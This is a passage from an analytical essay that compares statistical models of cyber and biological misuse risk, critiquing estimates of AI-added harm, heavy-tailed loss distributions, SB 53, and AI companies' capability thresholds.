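Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a log-normal distribution fits all 72 epidemics well, while a power law is an adequate substitute only for the 21 largest. The estimated exponent also rises as the fit is restricted to larger epidemics, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

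Like all log-normals, the curve Corral fitted has a finite average, which is about 25 million deaths. More than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Leaving those out lowers the average to about 11 million, which is still higher than the 7 million from the capped power law. The largest death toll a curve allows therefore matters more than whether its average is infinite in theory.

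A larger study using a different method, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), found a similar exponent of 0.71. It examined 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. The study fitted deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so an analyst who wants total deaths must also assume how long an epidemic lasts.

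Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years when it struck, because new epidemics were more frequent then. They excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and all epidemics after 1945. The curve they fitted therefore describes disease largely without modern medicine, yet they apply it to the present. In a conference abstract, they extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and got an average wait of less than 12,000 years, a figure that no observation comes close to testing.

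| Study | Quantity | Data | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per breach | Data breaches | 0.7 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per event | More than 150 multi-victim events | 0.74 |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Money lost per complaint | 60,985 complaints | 1.23 |
| Marani and colleagues | Share of world population killed per year | 395 epidemics | 0.71 |
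| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths per epidemic | 72 epidemics | 0.62 |

The similar exponents are evidence against the idea that only biological risk has a heavy tail. They don't show that cyber incidents and epidemics follow the same law, because they measure different quantities. Insurers' rules of thumb add to the uncertainty, since *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* puts the usual exponent for pandemics between 1.2 and 2, well above the exponents from both epidemic studies in the table.

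### Where the tails end

With an exponent below 1, each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the step before. In the insurance-claims fit, events ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare, so they add about 1.8 times as much expected harm. This continues until something limits how large an event can be.

Suppose epidemic deaths follow a power law that starts at 10,000 deaths, with α = 0.71. If no epidemic can kill more than 100 million people, the average is about 330,000 deaths. If the limit is 8 billion, the average is about 1.2 million. Only one epidemic in 700 would exceed 100 million deaths, but those epidemics would account for almost three-quarters of the higher average.

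The largest cyber losses are probably smaller than the largest biological ones, at least when measured in money. Halstead and Righetti put a rough ceiling of $150 billion on the damage from a worm. Martin Eling and colleagues modelled six extreme cyber events and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* presents that work and concludes that such losses are generally insurable, though very uncertain. By comparison, 10 million deaths would amount to $87.5 trillion at the value per death that Righetti uses, more than 400 times a $200 billion cyber loss.

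Modelers also have more data on very large cyberattacks than on very large biological attacks. Insurers can study many incidents with several victims and a few billion-dollar ones, then extrapolate to losses perhaps 10 or 100 times larger. Natural epidemics have a long record that includes the Black Death, but deliberate epidemics have none, so modelers must estimate their entire distribution from other sources.

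In both domains, people's reactions can limit the damage from a disaster. During NotPetya, companies that hadn't yet caught the worm switched off their computers. Modelling cited by Marani and colleagues suggests that without restrictions, COVID-19 could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. A curve fitted to past events reflects the effects of how people reacted at the time, but a future attack might spread too fast for people to react in the same way, or they might be better prepared.

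### Natural pandemics as a guide to deliberate ones

Righetti based the estimate of 2.5 million deaths (0.1 million to 10 million) on natural pandemics. If that interval describes a log-normal distribution, the median is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million, so 2.5 million is closer to the average than to the median.

Most of the sources behind the estimate imply averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The top of Righetti's interval is half the 20 million excess deaths that Righetti attributes to COVID-19, so it isn't a worst case.

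A deliberate epidemic could be more or less deadly than a natural one. An attacker might settle for the virus that is easiest to make, which may not be the deadliest. But someone who wants to cause deaths is less likely to cause one of the mildest epidemics. The forecasters Righetti consulted thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply, perhaps because such a virus would be very hard to design.

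AI could weaken that last reason. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.05% to 1.3%, but the assumed death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, and the top of its range from 10 million to 100 million. Expected deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because of the higher toll.

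Natural pandemics seem a reasonable guide to mid-sized biological attacks, since a known virus would spread through the same population, with the same health services, whether or not someone released it deliberately. They are a poor guide to the largest attacks, because the worst natural cases mostly predate modern medicine and no natural process selects a virus for the number of people it kills.

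### Ranking risks by median, average or threshold

Two risks can rank differently by mean and by median annual cost, even when people agree on the probability of each loss. In an invented example, risk A costs $10 billion every year, while risk B has a 1 in 200 chance each year of costing $3 trillion and otherwise costs nothing. Risk B ranks higher by mean, at $15 billion a year, but lower by median, which is zero.

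| Measure | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median yearly loss | $10 billion | $0 | A |
| Average yearly loss | $10 billion | $15 billion | B |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion | 100% | 0.5% | A |
| Chance of losing more than $100 billion | 0% | 0.5% | B |

The median is the least useful measure here because it would stay at zero even if risk B could destroy the world economy. That leaves a choice between the average, which is expected harm, and the probability that harm exceeds some large threshold.

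Any improvement in safety lowers expected harm. A safeguard that halves the damage from risk B saves $7.5 billion a year on average, which a government can compare with the safeguard's cost. The same safeguard would not help meet a limit on the chance of losing more than $100 billion, because the halved loss would still be $1.5 trillion. Analysts can also add up the expected harm from different risks.

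Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues against basing decisions about pandemics on an expected average or any single estimate, because nearly all the information is in the extremes. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of Dutch engineers, who build dykes for the highest sea levels they expect because the average sea level is of little use in predicting whether a dyke will hold. Treating a $3 trillion loss in one year as equal to $15 billion a year also understates it, because a country may be unable to recover from the larger loss.

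Limiting the probability of catastrophe also means that analysts don't have to know how far the tail extends beyond the threshold. They still have to estimate the chance of reaching it, and a cut-off based on probability can have odd results. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, uses a loss that a company should exceed in only one year in 200. A government that prepared only for events at least that likely would ignore a repeat of the 1918 influenza, expected once in 400 years. It would also ignore Righetti's baseline risk of 0.15% a year but act on the 1.0% estimated with AI.

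Expected harm is the more useful measure for ordinary cybercrime, because losses recur and the average is reasonably stable. An average means little for epidemics unless the analyst also gives the largest death toll included in it and the chance that deaths will exceed one or two very high thresholds.

### How insurers handle losses without precedent

Insurers can limit what they pay even when they can't limit the harm. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* notes that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, offer only limited cover when the exponent is 1 or less. Suppose losses start at $1 million and have an exponent of 0.74. The average loss is infinite in theory, but with a limit of $100 million per event the average payout is about $9.9 million. Losses above the limit fall on the victims or the state, so a government can't reduce the total harm by capping payouts.

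Insurers also use stress scenarios, in which they calculate what a specific disaster would cost them. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) does this for a failure that hits almost all of an insurer's customers. It assumes that individual losses are moderate, so the danger comes from the number of victims. These scenarios can show whether an insurer would survive, but they can't be used to calculate expected harm because they have no estimated probability.

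The US government runs a similar exercise for terrorism insurance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government gave insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack in Atlanta and asked them to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. Nothing like the attack had happened, but the insurers could estimate the losses because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. The exercise provides evidence about how much harm a successful attack would do, but the chance of the attack remains a matter of judgment.

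Carpenter and colleagues propose extending the exercise to advanced AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process to identify more disasters they hadn't yet imagined. In the researchers' mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, which leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet.

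Keeping the teams apart should help, since people who have spent weeks making a disaster plausible may overestimate its chances. But underwriters who price an epidemic attack would have the same limited evidence about intent and success as Righetti's reviewers. They could estimate the harm better by working out hospital costs, lost output and deaths for several sizes of epidemic, but to calculate expected harm they would still have to guess how likely each size is.

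## One formula applied to both domains

Anterola and colleagues apply the basic formula for expected harm to both cyber and biological misuse. They estimate that an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global cyber losses if anyone could pay to use it. They give no total for biology because they think the evidence is too thin to estimate attempts or harm. They describe the difference between the domains as one of kind, not degree. This fairly describes how well anyone can check the results, but many of their cyber inputs are guesses too.

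### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, but word them so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them. Anterola and colleagues therefore try to convert capability into added yearly harm. They start from the $500 billion estimate of what cybercrime costs the world and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they choose the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success so that multiplying the three and adding up the ten results gives exactly $500 billion.

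They then assume that AI leads to extra attempts, which have their own success probability. For phishing emails that steal passwords, they assume 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Kind of attack | Baseline attempts a year | Baseline success | Harm per success | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
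| Password phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
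| Break-ins through unknown flaws | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $60 million |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $180 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | $2 million |

Low-skill crime (the first four rows) contributes $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Attacks on large firms contribute $18 billion. The 60% success probability for those attacks comes from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts on AISI's undefended cyber range. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion a year, so most of the total doesn't depend on the test result.

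The table counts only the extra attempts, so criminals who were already active succeed no more often than before. The general formula can also include higher success rates for these existing attackers. If those in the first six rows used the same AI and reached the success rates of the extra attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

Other choices make the total too high. The $500 billion includes about $100 billion of spending on prevention, which isn't damage from successful attacks. Leaving it out and scaling everything down in proportion gives $54 billion. Anterola and colleagues also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although they believe AI defences are most mature against low-skill crime. If defences cancelled half of the added harm in the first four rows, the original total would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

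Even that adjustment applies only to the added harm, but better defences would also stop ordinary attacks. If they prevented about 14% of the original $500 billion, total losses would be no higher than before. The $67.9 billion is therefore an estimate only of the harm AI might add by helping attackers, and AI could even reduce cybercrime overall.

### Why biology has no total

For biology, Anterola and colleagues give the same formula, with harm in casualties instead of dollars, and split the success probability into six stages. They enter no values. The modern record contains almost no successful sophisticated attacks, nobody has observed the full chain of stages, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

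Anterola and colleagues also found no test of AI capability that covers the whole chain, that outsiders have validated and that the best models don't already pass. They think the cyber range comes close. The nearest biological equivalent is Anthropic's set of trials with human participants, but these have no standard form and outsiders can't repeat them. Expert panels could fill the gap, but Anterola and colleagues know of no published panel that has estimated every stage against an explicit baseline using a method validated across companies.

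They therefore specify only what a future threshold would need. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI raises the probability of success at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine these ranges. An AI model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulation, it multiplied the baseline probability of success by more than a chosen value, such as 2. Most of the increase would have to come from the hands-on stages, because AI models already score close to the maximum on some tests of the informational stages.

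On the usual reading of "90th percentile", a 10% chance that AI has doubled the success probability would be enough for a model to cross the threshold. The result could therefore depend on uncertainty alone. Suppose the best estimate of the ratio is 1.2. If the 90% interval extends a factor of 1.25 either way, the 90th percentile is about 1.4, below the threshold. If the interval extends a factor of 2 either way, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, above it. Some regulators may want that much caution, but a panel could then lower a model's result just by giving narrower ranges.

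The value of 2 is also hard to justify. Anterola and colleagues take it from Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, where it meant a doubling of scores, and a plan with twice the score needn't be twice as likely to work. A ratio also treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million the same as a rise from 10% to 20%, so the threshold wouldn't measure expected harm, which was supposed to be the basis of the method.

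### Required stages and alternative routes

If every stage of an attack must succeed, the attack's chance of success can't exceed that of the stage least likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues conclude that even very good help with information may not raise the chance of success much while the hands-on stages remain difficult. An invented example with three required stages shows when this is true.

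| | First information stage | Second information stage | Hands-on stage | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed attacker | 80% | 80% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Poorly informed attacker | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Either attacker with perfect information | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Perfect information makes the well-informed attacker 1.6 times as likely to succeed and the poorly informed one 25 times as likely, and expected harm rises by the same ratios. Although the hard stage limits success to 2% in both cases, help with information still matters unless attackers are already well informed or even a 2% chance of success would add little harm. Neither assumption is safe for beginners attempting an attack that could kill millions.

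Anterola and colleagues think attackers could pass two of the six biological stages by more than one route. Suppose a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and an attacker can try all of them. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A modeller who counts only one route would enter 10% and underestimate the overall chance of success by a factor of 2.7. With two such stages, the estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 7.

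An estimate of uplift based on one route can be too high or too low. If AI raises one of the three routes from 10% to 50%, the chance of passing the stage rises from 27% to 60%, about 2.2 times. A modeller who tracks only the improved route will report a fivefold rise, and one who tracks a different route will report no change. A safeguard that completely blocks one route would lower the chance only from 27% to 19%.

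Extra routes help attackers less if they would fail on all of them for the same lack of skill, or if a failed attempt alerts the police. The underestimate also disappears if the experts estimate the chance of passing the stage by any means. Righetti's broad factors for laboratory and operational success work this way, though broad questions are harder to answer. Anterola and colleagues do not settle whether the two stages have interchangeable routes, but suspect that the answer depends on the attacker's skill.

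### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

According to Anterola and colleagues, all three factors are based on observed frequencies for cyberattacks, so a wrong estimate can be corrected. They regard none of the three as observable for biological attacks, because nobody can test a model against attacks that have never happened.

The best argument for their view is that researchers can use data to show when even an invented cyber figure is wrong. Their baseline for national-scale attacks implies 1.2 successful attacks a year, each causing $10 billion in losses. Johansmeyer's catalogue of cyber catastrophes, which may overstate early losses, contains only nine events of that size since 1998, or about one every three years. Secret espionage can't explain the gap, because the $500 billion total excludes harm to national security.

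Their ransomware figures fit the available data better. They imply 125,000 successful attacks a year on small and large firms combined. If the FBI's 3,611 ransomware complaints represent a tenth of US cases, and the world has 3.8 times as many cases as the US, the worldwide total is about 137,000. Both multipliers are rough. But nobody can make even a rough comparison like this for epidemic attacks, so nobody can tell which of Righetti's two conflicting estimates of the number of attempts is closer to the truth.

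The opposing case starts from the fact that Anterola and colleagues chose the factors in their cyber table to fit a total, rather than observing them. That total is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If they changed one row, they would have to change another to keep the same total. They also acknowledge that the large share from low-skill crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

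They also estimate the chance of completing an attack on a large firm in two ways, with very different results. The cyber range gives 60%, while multiplying stage probabilities borrowed from the small-firm ransomware model gives 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap unresolved. But the borrowed probabilities describe criminals without AI, so the 8.4% should be compared with the 50% in the baseline column, which is still six times as high.

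There is some data on every factor for biological attacks, from recorded plots to the death tolls of natural pandemics, and Righetti combined such evidence into an overall estimate. Anterola and colleagues cite that work but use none of its numbers, although they use numbers from other work for cyberattacks.

Anterola and colleagues are right that researchers can use outcomes to correct a model of common cybercrime but can't yet do the same for a model of epidemics. However, this difference depends on how often attacks happen, and some of the cyberattacks they model are rare too. Their extra attempts at infrastructure disruption and national-scale attacks produce about one success in 380 years. They published that figure although nobody could check it either, so they could have published a total for biology with the same warnings. Leaving it out avoids false precision, but a reader who sees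 $67.9 billion for cyber and no figure for biology may conclude that biology is the smaller risk.

### Dollars and deaths

Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties to avoid putting a price on a life. Without a price, however, nobody can add the two risks or say which is larger. At Righetti's $8.75 million per death, the main AI scenario adds about $100 billion or $15 billion a year, depending on the estimate of attempts. That estimate relies on a guess about motive, so even with an agreed price, biology could rank above or well below the $67.9 billion for cyber.

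Measuring cyberattacks in money and biological attacks in deaths also leaves out part of the harm. A ransomware attack on a hospital can delay treatment and kill patients, and an epidemic can close businesses and schools. Analysts could report deaths and money separately for both domains. That would avoid putting a price on deaths, but it wouldn't produce a ranking if one risk caused more deaths and the other caused larger financial losses.

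### Yearly totals and single incidents

Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total with a figure from SB 53, the California law on advanced AI (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The two limits aren't equivalent, since at $8.75 million per death, 50 deaths come to about $440 million, and it would take about 114 to reach $1 billion.

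Because $67.9 billion is 68 times $1 billion, Anterola and colleagues conclude that unrestricted public access is too dangerous. They estimate that safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They also estimate that the same model would add $135.8 billion in harm if anyone could download it, $39.3 billion with ordinary safety filters and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could use it. They chose the multipliers behind these figures themselves. They defend their conclusion about public access most firmly, because the added harm would be $13.6 billion even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year.

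But the $67.9 billion is the sum of a very large number of incidents, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that passing $1 billion on this scale isn't the same as meeting the law's definition. In their table, only infrastructure disruption and national-scale attacks cost more than $1 billion per success on average. AI adds about a 0.26% chance a year of such a success and less than $10 million in expected harm. Righetti's main AI scenario adds more, raising the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths from 0.15% to 1.0%.

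That comparison could easily reverse, because harm per success is an average. AI also adds about one successful attack through a supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. If one in ten of these cost more than $1 billion, AI would add nearly 4% a year to the chance of a billion-dollar cyber incident. To apply the law's definition, analysts would need the distribution of harm for each kind of attack, which Anterola and colleagues don't estimate.

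SB 53 also treats the two domains differently. It covers a model that gives a person expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A gang that closely directs an AI through a ransomware attack seems to fall outside the cyber provision, however much damage it does. For biology, the law's limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below the 10,000 deaths at which Righetti's model starts, so a threshold designed for mass-casualty attacks could miss attacks that the law counts as catastrophic.

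The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, including how they define their thresholds, and to follow it. It doesn't ban models that pose such risks, and a developer that sets a weak threshold can still comply.

### How companies word their thresholds

The table summarises the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in the Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks that Anterola and colleagues quote.

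| Company and date | Cyber | Biology, lower level | Biology, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Replaces scarce world-class expertise for a well-resourced team |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
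| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or attacks such targets in new ways given only a goal | High: enables novices to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full technical work without human help |

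The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, even though the evidence there is thinner than for cyber. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so applying them requires at least a rough estimate of the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage they would cause, whereas OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High cyber threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. OpenAI states a baseline for its lower biological threshold, the tools available in 2021, but not for its cyber thresholds.

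Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which is newer than the one Anterola and colleagues analysed, rewords the upper biological threshold. The old threshold referred to significant help for expert-backed teams, and Anthropic had said that many models already gave such help if the wording was read literally. To meet the new threshold, a model must substitute for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The required harm has fallen from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it. Anthropic leaves SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents.

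Google DeepMind also published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. In a note added to its announcement of the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) describes new "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model at the High level only after sufficiently reducing the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* repeated the Critical cyber wording from April 2025 and announced that the company couldn't rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then.

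Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to argue for common thresholds. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the cyber range, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organisations at first, but without a threshold, outsiders had no published rule by which to predict or check that decision.

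The proposed common minimum for cyber is stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the range even once within 100 million tokens. The lower end of the exact confidence interval must also be above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run. This condition adds nothing, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that completes the range 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would be stricter, because a model would need 3 completions in 10 runs, but someone would have to justify the choice of 5%.

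### The EU's biological risk project

The missing stage estimates for biology may come from a project for the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees advanced AI under the EU's AI Act. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the project with SaferAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the planned outputs as threat models, tests for the chosen scenarios and assessments of leading AI models. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* announced the contract in late 2025 and said the team had a year of work ahead and would test whether proposed safeguards reduce the risk.

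No results appear to be public yet. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still described the stage estimates as future work. They say SaferAI leads the risk modelling. GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling. SaferAI led the ransomware model and GovAI published the estimate of global cybercrime losses, so the project will probably use similar methods. If its biological estimates are close to Righetti's, the agreement will be weaker evidence if the experts had seen Righetti's numbers first.
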